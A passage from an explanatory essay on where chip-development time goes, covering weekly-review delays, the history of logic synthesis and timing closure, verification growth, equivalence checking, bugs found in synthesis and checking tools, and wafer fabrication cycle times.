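Even a very good prediction would not settle who is responsible. Once the factory has made the masks, the company usually cannot fix a design mistake with a software update and has to pay for new masks. *Between Spark and Silicon* treats acceptance as an institution's decision, not as a finding that the chip is safe or correct. Some suppliers of AI agents make the same distinction. Tymeline, whose agents coordinate chip projects, bars them from approving tape-out or ordering another round of manufacturing, according to WFTV's *AI agents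 take on coordination work in chip development*.

People therefore still sign off on chips partly for technical reasons and partly as a matter of policy. A company willing to accept the losses could let software approve a cheap test chip tomorrow. Few managers have much reason to let software approve an expensive product, since only 5 percent of IC/ASIC participants in the 2026 survey reported first-silicon success.

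### Short decisions and long waits

These decisions may take few hours of work and still hold up a project for weeks. Suppose 20 engineers each work 40 hours a week on a chip for 100 weeks, a total of 80,000 hours. Twenty questions on the critical path need a decision from a weekly review. Each decision takes ten people an hour, so the decisions use 200 hours, or 0.25 percent of the work.

If the questions come up at random times, each waits half a week on average for the next weekly review. Twenty questions in sequence delay the project by ten weeks, or 10 percent of the schedule. Holding the review twice a week would save five weeks without anyone having to decide faster. The reviews would look too small to matter in a calculation based on hours worked.

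Shrikar Nag, the founder of Tymeline, argues that even well-run chip programmes rely on information that is one or two weeks old because reviews take place only every week or two. He sells software for this problem, and the article has no measurements of how much time the software saves. In his company's example, a supplier delivers a block four weeks late. The late block may add hardly any work for the customer's team, but the project loses up to four weeks waiting for it unless engineers can do other work in the meantime.

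Working hours can also affect how much time a faster tool saves. Lee and colleagues describe engineers who start an eight-hour run in the evening and read the results the next morning. If a new version finishes in four hours, the engineers still read the results in the morning, so the twofold speedup of that stage saves the project no time. If the run takes one hour, they can start it after breakfast and try several changes in a day. The tool then saves much more time than its share of the old schedule would suggest.

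To find out which waits lengthen a project, a company would need to record when each task was ready to start, when someone started it, when it ended and what depended on it. *Between Spark and Silicon* recommends keeping such records when testing AI tools. The survey's averages and the Microsoft figures lack this information, so they can show where engineers put much of their effort but not what is delaying a particular project.

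## Where did the bottleneck move after logic synthesis was automated?

In the 1960s and 1970s, much of the labour in chip design went into the layout. Technicians copied engineers' sketches onto sheets of red film, cut the film with knives to define each layer, and shrank the result photographically to as little as a hundredth of its size to make the masks. Wong and colleagues note that one slip of the blade could ruin weeks of work. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, had already suggested that automated procedures might turn a logic diagram into hardware "without any special engineering" (quoted in EEJournal, 2006).

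By 1972, IBM had an automated system for placing and wiring the components of simple chips, but engineers still had to draw the logic diagram gate by gate. That became harder as chips grew. EEJournal reports that by about 1980, chips at National Semiconductor, a large manufacturer, were getting too big to design by hand.

### How synthesis replaced hand-drawn gates

Logic synthesis does this work in three steps. It first translates the RTL into Boolean equations, which state each output as a combination of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Suppose an output should be on when *a* and *b* are both on, or when *a* and *c* are both on. A direct translation takes two AND gates and an OR gate.

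Next, in logic minimisation, the tool looks for a smaller circuit with the same function. Here, (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*) equals *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), which needs only two gates. Finally, the tool maps the equations to a cell library, the factory's catalogue of ready-made gates. If the library has a single cell that computes *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), the tool can use that instead of two separate gates.

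Timing also affects these choices. Combining four signals with two-input AND gates takes three gates, arranged as a balanced tree or a chain. In the tree, every signal passes through two gates. In the chain, the first two signals pass through three gates and the last passes through only one, so the chain is better if one signal arrives late.

The number of possible input combinations doubles with every added input, so twenty inputs have about a million combinations and thirty have about a billion. Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000) explain in *EDA in IBM* that IBM's early synthesis programs ran into this exponential growth. The company's Logic Synthesis System, begun in 1979, avoided the problem by repeatedly improving small pieces of the circuit. Its developers had realised that the result did not have to be optimal, since the engineers' own circuits were not. It only had to meet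 the same requirements for speed, area and testability. IBM first used the system in production in 1982, on mainframe chips.

University research advanced at the same time. In 1984 four researchers published a book of minimisation algorithms, known as the Espresso book, which Villa (2019) places at the start of modern logic synthesis. One of the four, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, later reviewed the field's first forty years in a keynote lecture, published as *The tides of EDA* (2003). De Micheli (2022), in *Strange loops in design and technology*, summarises the lecture's three ages of EDA, in which pioneers laid the foundations, entrepreneurs founded the leading companies, and the field then matured.

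Synthesis became a commercial product through a group at General Electric. A member recalls in Electronic Design's *Technology X* that the group first tested its program on an existing circuit of about 70 gates. The program's version was 30 percent smaller and 30 percent faster than the engineers' own. On later designs, the program did in hours work that had taken months. The designers did not believe the results, so the group had to write another program that drew the new netlist as a schematic for them to check. Former members of the group founded Synopsys in 1986, and a year later the company released Design Compiler, the first commercial synthesis tool.

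These results come from one of the technology's inventors, who had an interest in its success. Even so, going from months to hours speeds up the stage by a factor of perhaps a hundred. Engineers now wrote RTL instead of drawing gates, and other parts of the project began to delay them.

### Timing closure

A signal takes time to pass through gates and to travel along the wires between them. As transistors shrank, gates became faster, but wires became thinner, which raised their resistance. The delay of a plain wire also grows roughly with the square of its length. By the mid-1990s, Darringer and colleagues write, delay was shifting from the gates to the wires, and synthesis needed new techniques to handle this.

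Synthesis ran before placement, and a netlist does not show how far apart the gates are, so the tool had to guess the wire delays. In the mid-1980s, IBM estimated them from the type of each connection and the number of gates it joined.

An invented example shows why these guesses became a problem. Suppose each signal must arrive within 1 nanosecond. On an older chip, the gates on one path take 0.8 nanoseconds, and the synthesis tool estimates 0.1 for the wires. If the wires take twice as long as estimated, the signal arrives at 1 nanosecond, which is still on time. On a newer chip, the gates take 0.4 nanoseconds and the estimate for the wires is 0.5. The estimated total is again 0.9, but if the wires take twice as long as estimated, the signal arrives at 1.4 nanoseconds, which is 0.4 too late.

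Guesses that were right on average did not help much, because a few unusually long wires among thousands could spoil the design.

Teams therefore went back and forth between synthesis and layout. They placed the gates, measured the wires, and ran synthesis again with better estimates. Synthesis then used larger gates or a different circuit for the slow paths. This changed the placement, which made other wires longer and other paths slow. At IBM, logic designers began running this loop themselves instead of waiting for results from the layout department.

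Synthesis made the loop worse in one respect, because a seemingly trivial change to the RTL could produce a completely different netlist, and the work already done on the layout would be lost. IBM's second synthesis program, BooleDozer, addressed this by comparing the old and new designs and protecting the logic that had not changed.

The more general remedy was to do synthesis and placement together. In IBM's version, placement-driven synthesis, the program starts with logic alone but soon assigns the gates to regions of a coarse grid. It can then estimate wire lengths from the gates' positions while it can still restructure the logic. As the circuit settles, the program divides the grid into smaller regions, which improves the estimates. It can also add buffers where the layout needs them to strengthen signals along long wires. A timing program updates only the delays that each change affects,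 because recalculating every delay on the chip each time would take too long.

The timing bottleneck came mostly from the manufacturing process, not from automating synthesis. Engineers who chose gates by hand would also have had to guess the wire delays, and the wires would have been just as slow. Synthesis did affect how often teams ran into the problem.

### Verification

Synthesis let engineers describe more logic in the same time, but the number of situations in which the logic could fail grew much faster. A chip stores its current state in register bits, each of which can be 0 or 1. A block with 20 register bits has up to about a million states, and a block with 40 has up to about a trillion. Many of these states can never occur, but it is difficult to determine which ones can.

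Verification work doesn't grow as fast as the number of states, because engineers test only a sample of them. But each test becomes slower as designs grow. Darringer and colleagues report that IBM's simulator ran a processor with 1 million transistors at 350 clock cycles per second, and a system of eight larger processors, with 128 million transistors in all, at 10 cycles per second. At that speed, one workstation would need more than three years to simulate a billion cycles, which a real chip running at 1 GHz completes in one second. IBM could simulate a billion cycles in a weekend by spreading the tests over hundreds or thousands of workstations.

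Reused blocks save design work but add interactions. Going from ten blocks to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs never exchange data directly, but many share memory, connections or power. Two blocks with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states, including some that neither block's own tests produced.

By 2001, teams designing microprocessors had about two verification engineers for every design engineer. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), the design chapter of a forecast of the industry's needs, listed this ratio among the signs of a crisis. Ten years later, *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) again described verification as a bottleneck in crisis.

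Verification was already a major task before synthesis, however. IBM's 3081 mainframe was the company's first product to rely on simulation for functional verification. The team found 84 percent of the logic errors before building the hardware. IBM first used its synthesis system in production on a later machine's chips, so engineers apparently designed the 3081's logic without it.

Standards also rose. By 2000, the share of logic errors that IBM expected to miss before building hardware had fallen from 16 percent to under 4 percent, even though its machines had become far more complex. Some of the growth in verification therefore produced better results.

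Synthesis reduced gate-level verification work. Once equivalence checking could prove that the netlist matched the RTL, IBM no longer had to repeat its functional tests on the gates, but it still had to establish that the RTL itself was correct.

### Software and firmware

Chip companies also saved design work by putting many copies of a processor core on one chip. Engineers design and verify the core once, and every further copy adds millions of gates with little extra effort. But the copies do nothing useful until someone writes software that divides the work among them. The 2011 roadmap attributes recent gains in hardware productivity to filling chips with processor cores and memory, which provide new functions only with additional software.

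The way engineers sped up the hardware work directly created other work, much of it on firmware, drivers and other software that must fit the particular chip. Software teams can start on an emulator, but they cannot finish until the hardware stops changing.

The size of this shift is uncertain. Both roadmaps put software at 80 percent of the cost of developing embedded systems, which are products with a computer built in. But in the 2011 edition's own example, a chip for portable devices, software costs $14.1 million and hardware costs $25.7 million, so software is 35 percent of the total. The example counts only software closely related to the hardware, while the 80 percent figure probably covers much more of the finished product's software.

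The 35 percent also depends on the model's single assumption that a new method, which lets programmers work on a simulated chip, made them four times as productive in 2011. In the roadmap's figures, software cost more than hardware from 2007 to 2010, and this assumed gain is why it cost less in 2011. Without the gain, software would have cost about $56 million that year, more than two thirds of the total.

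Hardware and software have become hard to separate since then. Siemens EDA reports that nearly all projects in its 2026 survey include embedded processors, and that firmware has become a more visible cause of respins.

Automating the work above RTL has proved harder. In 1984, IBM began work on behavioural synthesis, which takes a description of what a circuit should do and assigns operations to clock cycles. IBM used its program throughout the company, but in 2011 the ITRS still considered efficient behavioural synthesis unrealised. People continued to make most of the design decisions above the level of gates.

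### What would chips have cost without new tools?

The ITRS called design cost the greatest threat to continued progress in semiconductors. It described a design productivity gap, in which the number of transistors on a chip grew faster than engineers' ability to use them in meaningful designs. To show the value of better design methods, it compared the estimated cost of a chip with what the same chip would have cost at 1990 productivity.

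The model divides the number of logic gates by the number one engineer can complete in a year, then multiplies the resulting engineer-years by the annual cost of an engineer and their software tools. The assumed values for 1990 are 4,000 gates per engineer-year, $181,568 for salary and overheads, and $99,301 for tools. Salaries grow by 5 percent a year and tool costs by 3.9 percent, with slower growth in some years after 2001.

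The 2001 example is a 3-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser. Productivity had risen to 91,000 gates per engineer-year by then, so the design takes 33 engineer-years at about $460,000 each, or $15 million. At 1990 productivity, it would take 750 engineer-years and cost $342 million.

| | 2001 example | 2011 example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 3 million | 48.9 million |
| Gates per engineer-year | 91,000 | 1.2 million |
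| Engineer-years | 33 | 41 |
| Hardware design cost | $15 million | $25.7 million |
| Cost at 1990 productivity | $342 million | $7,708 million |

The engineer-years in the table follow from the roadmap's numbers. Productivity rose 13-fold between the two examples, but the number of gates rose 16-fold, so the larger chip takes slightly more work despite the better methods.

The 300-fold difference in cost for 2011 is 1.2 million divided by 4,000, so it is only as reliable as those two productivity figures, which the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated for the ITRS. A Japanese roadmap group's estimate of productivity in 1999 was 6 to 12 times Gartner's. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints that the ITRS cost chart was based on one company's data for a single design. Semico sells its own market research on design costs, so it had an interest in criticising a free alternative,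 but its questions about how the chart treated reuse and software were reasonable.

The model also gives little information about synthesis, because its starting point is the RTL method of 1990, which already relied on synthesis. The savings come from later changes, mostly reuse. Designing with small, large and very large ready-made blocks, and copying processor cores, together account for a factor of about 37. All the other improvements account for a factor of about 8, including a staffing change in which a single engineer takes a block from RTL to finished layout. The integrated tools that joined synthesis to layout raised productivity by 64 percent in the model, far less than the roughly fourfold gain from small reusable blocks.

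The software estimates are even weaker. The 2011 edition states that productivity for hardware-dependent software doubles only every five years, which would be a fourfold gain per decade, but in its cost model, software productivity rises 30-fold between 2001 and 2011.

Nobody would have spent $7.7 billion designing a chip for a portable device. Without the new methods, companies would have made simpler chips, as the ITRS acknowledges. The comparison therefore shows how much design work the new methods made affordable. Because it counts engineer-years instead of calendar time, we can't tell from it how much sooner any project finished.

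Estimates of the productivity gap are equally rough. Wong and colleagues write that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and design productivity by 20 percent. At those rates, the work per chip would grow ninefold in a decade. In the ITRS model, productivity grew by 31 percent a year from 1990 to 2011, and the work per chip grew by only about a quarter between its 2001 and 2011 examples.

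### Automation or larger designs?

The bottleneck can also move without automation, if chips get larger and the work in some stages grows faster than in others. The invented figures below separate the effect of automation from that of chip size, assuming that a chip twice as large needs twice as much gate design and three times as much verification.

| Project | Gate design (weeks) | Verification (weeks) | Other stages (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Verification share |
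|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip, gates drawn by hand | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 20% |
| Original chip, with synthesis | 1 | 20 | 40 | 61 | 33% |
| Larger chip, gates drawn by hand | 80 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 33% |
| Larger chip, with synthesis | 2 | 60 | 40 | 102 | 59% |

Either change alone raises verification from a fifth of the project to a third. Together they raise it to 59 percent, and the project takes about as long as it did before the changes. With growth alone, gate design would still have taken longer than verification, and few companies would have accepted the 180-week schedule.

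The history fits this combined explanation better than either cause alone. Chips were already becoming too large to design by hand before synthesis was available, and synthesis then removed an obstacle to further growth. IBM's largest automatically laid-out chips grew from 40,000 gates in 1984 to 24 million in 1999, whereas engineers at General Electric had needed months for far smaller designs. The growth in chip size also required factories to fit more transistors on each chip.

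Cost estimates for repeated designs also point to growth. CDRinfo's *28nm SoC Development Costs Doubled From The 40nm Node* reports Semico's estimate that repeatedly designing a complex chip for the same generation of factory technology, 45 nanometres, would get 12.7 percent cheaper each year. Costs rose when companies moved to a newer generation, which usually meant more transistors and new physical problems. This is one firm's forecast, but it suggests that design work gets easier when the type of chip and the factory technology stay the same.

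The industry also planned to use most of its productivity gains to design larger chips. The 2001 roadmap called for output per engineer to rise almost 100-fold by 2016, but for the time to design a new chip to fall only from 12 months to 9. Actual project times may have differed, but these targets show that the industry did not expect a hundredfold gain in productivity to make projects anywhere near a hundred times faster.

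How much each cause contributed to the shift is still unknown. *Between Spark and Silicon* argues that comparing the speed of hardware development across decades is meaningless unless the chips, teams and acceptance standards are similar, and that no public record allows such a comparison. The General Electric tests did compare the same circuits with and without synthesis, but they covered only the step from equations to netlist.

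## How do engineers check automated synthesis, and what does checking cost?

Engineers had good reasons to check a netlist produced by a program. A synthesis tool rewrites logic aggressively to meet limits on speed and power, and a mistake in one rewriting rule can change what the circuit does. Other programs then alter the netlist, for example to add test circuitry, and engineers sometimes edit it by hand to make a late fix.

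Before formal proof became practical, teams checked the netlist by simulating it with the tests they had written for the RTL and comparing the results. Gate-level simulation is slow, and it finds only the errors that the tests trigger. If a faulty circuit gives a wrong result for just one of the 4.3 billion possible pairs of 16-bit numbers, ten million random tests have about a 0.2 percent chance of finding the fault.

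Equivalence checking proves that the gates match the RTL for every input. In *High-Level vs. RTL Combinational Equivalence*, Hu calls it one of the biggest successes of formal verification and writes that it completely replaced simulation for this comparison.

### How the proof works

The checker first matches the registers in the RTL with those in the netlist. It then cuts both circuits at the registers, treating each register's output as an input to the logic after it and each register's input as an output of the logic before it. The remaining pieces are combinational, meaning their outputs depend only on their present inputs.

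Suppose both versions start with the same values in their matched registers. If every piece computes the same results from the same inputs in both versions, the registers still agree after one clock cycle, and therefore after every later cycle. A proof about a single cycle is therefore enough to cover runs of any length.

Next, the checker joins the two versions into one circuit, called a miter. Each pair of matching outputs feeds an exclusive-OR gate, which gives 1 only when its two inputs differ, and an OR gate combines the results. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. The miter outputs 1 only for inputs on which the two versions differ, so the checker uses a solver to determine whether any such input exists.

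The two circuits from the logic minimisation example are *f* = *ab* + *ac* and *g* = *a*(*b* + *c*), where a product means AND and a plus sign means OR. One kind of solver builds a binary decision diagram, which represents a function as a sequence of questions about its inputs. If *a* is 0, *f* is 0. If *a* is 1, *f* is 1 when *b* is 1 and equals *c* when *b* is 0. The diagram for *g* is the same. If the order of the questions is fixed and the program merges duplicate parts, each function has only one diagram, so identical diagrams prove that *f* and *g* are equivalent.

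A satisfiability (SAT) solver instead searches for input values that make *f* and *g* differ. If *f* is 1, then *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* must be 1, which makes *g* 1 as well. If *g* is 1, then *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* must again be 1, so *f* is also 1. No input values make *f* and *g* differ, so the circuits are equivalent.

Suppose instead that a faulty tool had produced *a*(*b* ⊕ *c*), with an exclusive-OR in place of the OR. This circuit agrees with *f* on seven of the eight input combinations. The solver would return the eighth, in which all three inputs are 1, and an engineer could simulate that case to see the error.

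### Why the solver usually finishes

In the worst case, decision diagrams and SAT solvers both need resources that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Hu reports that on real industrial problems, the diagrams become too big to compute, and a SAT solver takes too long if it is given the whole problem at once.

Equivalence checking is still usually practical because both circuits come from the same RTL. Synthesis leaves many internal points that compute the same function in both versions, and the checker can prove those points equal first. In Hu's example, one circuit computes (*b* AND *c*) AND *d*, the other computes *b* AND (*c* AND *d*), and each combines its result with *a* in an exclusive-OR gate. The checker proves the two inner results equal and replaces the logic behind them with a new input *x*. Both outputs are now *a* ⊕ *x*, so the circuits are equivalent. Hu calls the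 introduction of these replacement points, known as cutpoints, the major practical breakthrough in the field.

The checker looks for wires that might be equivalent by simulating both circuits on a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs and recording the values on every wire. Wires whose values differ on any input cannot be equivalent. If the values all match, the solver tries to prove the wires equivalent, working from the inputs towards the outputs so that each proven pair simplifies the later proofs. This is called sweeping, and *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes it as the most popular way to simplify a miter.

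Hu reports measurements from a related problem, where the checker compared a software model with the gates of a decoder that finds the length of Intel processor instructions. For a version with 97 instructions and an input buffer of size 16, cutpoints reduced the run time from 1,188 seconds to 1.1. With a buffer twice as large, the checker ran out of memory without cutpoints but finished in 2.35 seconds with them.

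Cutpoints can also produce false mismatches, because replacing logic with a new input loses information about that logic. Suppose *x* stands for *b* AND *c* AND *d*. If one circuit outputs *x* and the other outputs *b* AND *x*, they are equivalent, since *x* can be 1 only when *b* is 1. But a solver that treats *x* as a free input can set *b* to 0 and *x* to 1 and report a difference that can never occur. The checker then has to restore some of the missing information and try again.

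Much of this work began at IBM, which was comparing circuits by analysis before it used synthesis in production. On the 3081 mainframe, its engineers used Boolean comparison to check that the detailed logic matched flowcharts of the machine's behaviour. Brand, also at IBM, reported in *Verification of large synthesized designs* (1993) that existing techniques could compare only a limited range of functions. Brand extended that range by dividing the problem into parts and using a test generator, a program that searches for inputs that expose a fault in a circuit.

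*Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that combines decision diagrams, SAT search, random simulation and structural simplification. To compare two circuits, the program represents them as a single graph of two-input AND gates and inverters. Before adding an AND gate, it looks for an existing one with the same inputs to reuse, so identical parts of the two circuits merge before any solver runs. This removes a lot of logic, since 30 to 50 percent of the gates first generated from industrial RTL are redundant. The program then alternates between decision diagrams and SAT search, raising the time and memory limits each round, so that it doesn't spend too long on a method poorly suited to the problem.

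In 2006, Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues worked to speed up SAT-based checking and extend it to larger circuits. They chose the simulation inputs more carefully and simplified the circuit with quick synthesis steps between SAT attempts.

### The costs of checking

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) measured how long checking took on randomly generated designs of up to a few thousand lines. Checking time mostly grew exponentially with design size, and about 5 percent of the checks reached the 15-minute limit. When they combined all the outputs of each design into one bit with exclusive-OR gates, about 29 percent reached the limit.

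Random designs may be harder or easier to check than real ones, but *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* also identifies logic with many exclusive-OR gates as hard for solvers. According to the paper, aggressive synthesis also makes the two circuits less alike, which removes the internal matches that sweeping needs. Heavier optimisation can therefore make a tool's output harder to check.

Fujitsu's paper *論理等価性検証システム* ("logic equivalence verification system") reports that the company's checker, ASSURE, works on real designs of several million gates. ASSURE also saves engineers time by matching registers automatically and helping them locate design errors.

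Setting up a check takes work too, because the checker needs a correct model of every component in the netlist. Herklotz and Wickerson needed a lot of trial and error to check the output of Quartus Prime, Intel's synthesis tool, because the documentation didn't explain how the registers behave. They also had to switch off some optimisations that replaced ordinary logic with encrypted components.

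When the checker reports a mismatch, someone has to find out why. The synthesis tool may have made a mistake, the checker may have paired the wrong registers, or one version may be in a test mode while the other is not. The checker itself may also have a bug. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues point out in *Who checks the checkers?* that an engineer may then have to rewrite a correct design to work around it.

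Some optimisations are hard to check because they move registers. Suppose the logic before a register takes 1.2 nanoseconds and the logic after it takes 0.6. Moving a 0.3-nanosecond AND gate from before the register to after it makes both sides take 0.9 nanoseconds, so the clock can run a third faster. But the original circuit stored the gate's single output in one register, while the new one stores the gate's two inputs in two registers, so the checker can no longer pair registers between the two circuits.

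To prove such circuits equivalent, a checker has to account for several clock cycles and the registers' initial values. IBM built an internal tool for this and extended it to designs with tens of thousands of register bits. A team with only the simpler kind of checker may have to give up the faster clock to keep its proof of equivalence.

Checking is also harder when the reference is a software model instead of RTL. Hu describes a short program that counts how many of seven data items match a key. Each item either matches or doesn't, so the program has 128 possible paths. Random simulation is also much less useful for finding cutpoints, because each input follows only one path. This makes design above RTL harder to automate, since the output of a tool that starts from a more abstract description is harder to check.

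### Bugs in the tools

Herklotz and Wickerson tested whether synthesis tools can be trusted. Their program, Verismith, generates random but valid designs in Verilog, a language for writing RTL. It runs each design through a synthesis tool and checks the netlist against the original. If the two differ, it removes parts of the design until only a small example of the error remains. The tests covered five tools for FPGAs and took 18,000 hours of processor time.

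| Tool and version | Random designs | Designs with a wrong netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27.1%) |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 |

Yosys is open source, and the others are commercial. The fifth tool, Quartus Prime Lite, failed on 17 of 43 designs, all because of one operation on signed numbers. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 bugs to the developers. Seven produced wrong netlists, three crashed a synthesis tool, and one was in a simulator they used to confirm the results.

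One of the Yosys bugs involved a 3-bit multiplication. The design multiplied an input by 6 and shifted a 1 to the right by the result. For an input of 4, the product is 24, but only its lowest three bits count, and these are all 0, so the 1 should have stayed where it was. Yosys kept all the bits of the product and shifted the 1 by 24 places, so the output was 0.

The percentages in the table don't measure how often real designs go wrong, because one bug can cause thousands of failures and engineers rarely write code like Verismith's. But the tests do show that engineers still need to check each new design, even if the tool handled earlier ones correctly. When Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same designs through four versions of Vivado, the 2017 version failed on more of them than the two 2016 versions did.

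*Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) warns that bugs in these tools can pass unnoticed into the finished hardware. Its program, Lin-Hunter, generates more varied designs to try to find more of them.

Later tools can also introduce errors. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, ran 57,316 random netlists through the placement and routing stage of AMD's Vivado. About 3.3 percent came out with a different function. Cosgrove and colleagues traced these failures to two bugs in optimisations that the tool applies during layout, and AMD has confirmed and fixed one.

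To save time, their program tries the fastest check first. It compares the structure of the two netlists, which settles the easy cases. If the structures differ, it calls a SAT solver, and if the solver runs out of time, it simulates both netlists on 100,000 random inputs. A netlist that passes only the simulation is presumed equivalent, so some errors may have gone undetected.

Checkers have bugs too. Pardalos and colleagues tested three commercial programs that compare RTL with a software model. They generated small programs that take no input and always return the same number, then used each checker to compare them with RTL that outputs that number. They found 16 bugs, and the vendors confirmed 12. In nine of the 16, the checker accepted a design it should have rejected. This is the most dangerous kind of error because companies use these tools to approve designs for manufacture.

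An imperfect checker is still useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the synthesis tool. If synthesis goes wrong on 1 percent of designs and the checker misses 1 percent of those errors, one design in 10,000 has an undetected fault. That calculation doesn't hold if the two programs share code. Herklotz and Wickerson used part of Yosys to prepare designs for checking, so when they tested Yosys, a bug in that part could affect both sides of the comparison and stay hidden.

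Engineers can also prove that a checking algorithm is correct. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes a sweeping program with a proof that its simplifications preserve the circuit's function.

### What the proof leaves open

An equivalence check does not catch a mistake in the RTL if the netlist reproduces it. Engineers still need functional verification to find such mistakes, and someone has to decide what the chip should do.

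The proof also doesn't cover timing, since a slow circuit and a fast one can compute the same function. Cosgrove and colleagues note that NASA's handbook for programmable chips recommends simulating the design again with the delays from the finished layout. Hu's statement that equivalence checking replaced gate-level simulation therefore applies only to checking the function.

*Between Spark and Silicon* makes the same distinction for changes to an existing design. An equivalence proof can extend an earlier result about the circuit's function to the changed design if the assumptions about resets and the circuit's surroundings still hold. Earlier results on timing, power or side-channel leaks of secret data need separate evidence.

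### When automation pays

The speedup of an automated stage depends on the time for checking and repair as well as the time for generation. Let *M* be the time people need to do the stage by hand, *G* the time the tool needs, *C* the time for checking, *p* the chance that the result fails the check and *R* the time for repair. On average,

stage speedup = *M* / (*G* + *C* + *pR*)

Suppose gate design takes 200 working days by hand, while synthesis takes one day and equivalence checking another. If one design in ten needs five days of repair, the average total is 2.5 days and the stage speedup is 80. If the team has to replace equivalence checking with 50 days of simulation, the speedup falls to 3.9, and even an instant synthesis tool would raise it only to 4.0. If checking takes 200 days, the team would finish sooner by drawing the gates by hand, provided it would trust its own work without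 the same check.

These 200 days of gate design make up 40 percent of a project that originally took 500 working days. Synthesis with the fast check speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.65, close to the maximum of 1.67. With the slow simulation the factor is 1.42, so the project's share of the possible gain depends on how fast the checking is.

A quick check can also make an unreliable tool useful. Suppose a tool produces a correct netlist only half the time, but each attempt takes one day to generate and one to check. If the attempts are independent, the team needs two attempts and four days on average, which is still 50 times faster than working by hand. If each attempt took 50 days to check, the average would rise to 102 days, and the stage speedup would be below two.

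Skipping the check sometimes saves time. If 2 percent of netlists have a serious error and another round of manufacture takes 100 working days, skipping the check loses two days on average, more than the one day the check takes. On an FPGA, where a repair might take five days, skipping it loses only a tenth of a day on average. Herklotz and Wickerson write that engineers working on large designs often skip the check after synthesis or leave it until late in the project. These engineers may be accepting more risk than they realise, because nobody knows the error rate for ordinary designs.

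Equivalence checking takes little effort partly because engineers can compare the synthesized circuit with an exact reference, the RTL. Hu mentions a signal-processing circuit that only approximates an ideal mathematical algorithm, but that people accept because users found the result good enough. No solver can prove such a circuit correct until someone has determined how much error users will tolerate, which may require another user study for each new version.

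## How much time do fabrication, bring-up and respins add?

A solver can often compare two circuits in hours, but engineers wait months after tape-out for the first chips. In the hypothetical 100-week project, fabrication takes 12 weeks and bring-up takes 13, and the first chips are good enough to sell, which few real projects achieve.

### Why a wafer takes months

A factory builds a chip from the bottom up and must finish each layer before starting the next. For each layer, machines deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive material, expose that coating through a mask, etch the pattern and clean the surface. A chip has dozens of layers, and the wafer passes through the whole line of machines again for each one (*Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry*, 2026). *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh,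 Shekari and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of steps in the hundreds. Counts in the thousands probably include each small operation as a separate step.

Because wafers return to the same machines repeatedly, a wafer on its fifth layer may need the same machine at the same time as one on its thirtieth. Machines break down, and some process wafers in batches, so the first wafers to arrive wait until the batch is full.

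Suppose a wafer needs 500 steps that take an hour each on average. Processing alone takes 500 hours, or three weeks. If arrivals and processing times vary at random and every machine is busy 75 percent of the time, the simplest queueing formula gives an average wait of three hours before each step. The total is then 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. At 80 percent, it is 15 weeks. The machines are expensive, so the factory has good reason to keep them busy even though each customer then waits longer.

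These numbers are invented, but a SemiWiki forum contributor says from experience that wafers do spend a lot of time queued at a machine or waiting for the rest of their lot. Another contributor cites a rule of thumb that a good factory needs 1.5 to 2 days per mask layer. At that rate, a chip with 40 mask layers would take 60 to 80 days, and one with 80 would take 120 to 160.

### Cycle times

Published fabrication cycle times are scarce. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. More recent figures come from Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer that plans to start mass production in 2027. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports the company's claim at a conference that 120 days is typical for 2-nanometre chips, currently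 the most advanced generation, and that it would need only 50.

| Wafer fabrication | Time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all processes | about 12 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| Advanced processes | 14 to 20 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| 2 nm, typical | 120 days (17 weeks) | Rapidus, 2025 |
| 2 nm, Rapidus's promise | 50 days (7 weeks) | Rapidus, 2025 |
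| 2 nm, Rapidus's promise for urgent lots | 15 days (2 weeks) | Rapidus, 2025 |

The typical 120 days is in the middle of the 2021 range, so the most advanced chips probably don't get through the factory much faster than they did then. But Rapidus has an interest in making its competitors look slow, and its own times are only promises.

TechInsights' *Market Model* (2025) gives average order lead times of 12.0 weeks for automotive chips and 13.2 weeks for others in the second quarter of 2025. These averages can be shorter or longer than fabrication time, because a customer may get chips from stock or wait weeks before the factory starts on an order.

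After fabrication, the manufacturer tests the chips on the wafer, cuts them apart, packages them and tests them again. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that this adds about six weeks. A design team that needs only a few samples for bring-up can get them sooner.

Production also needs an acceptable yield (the fraction of chips on each wafer that work). Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that manufacturers used to reach a commercial yield 3 to 6 months after tape-out, and that advanced processes now take about a year. A project therefore finishes much earlier if it ends with the first working sample than if it ends with chips on sale.

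### Bring-up

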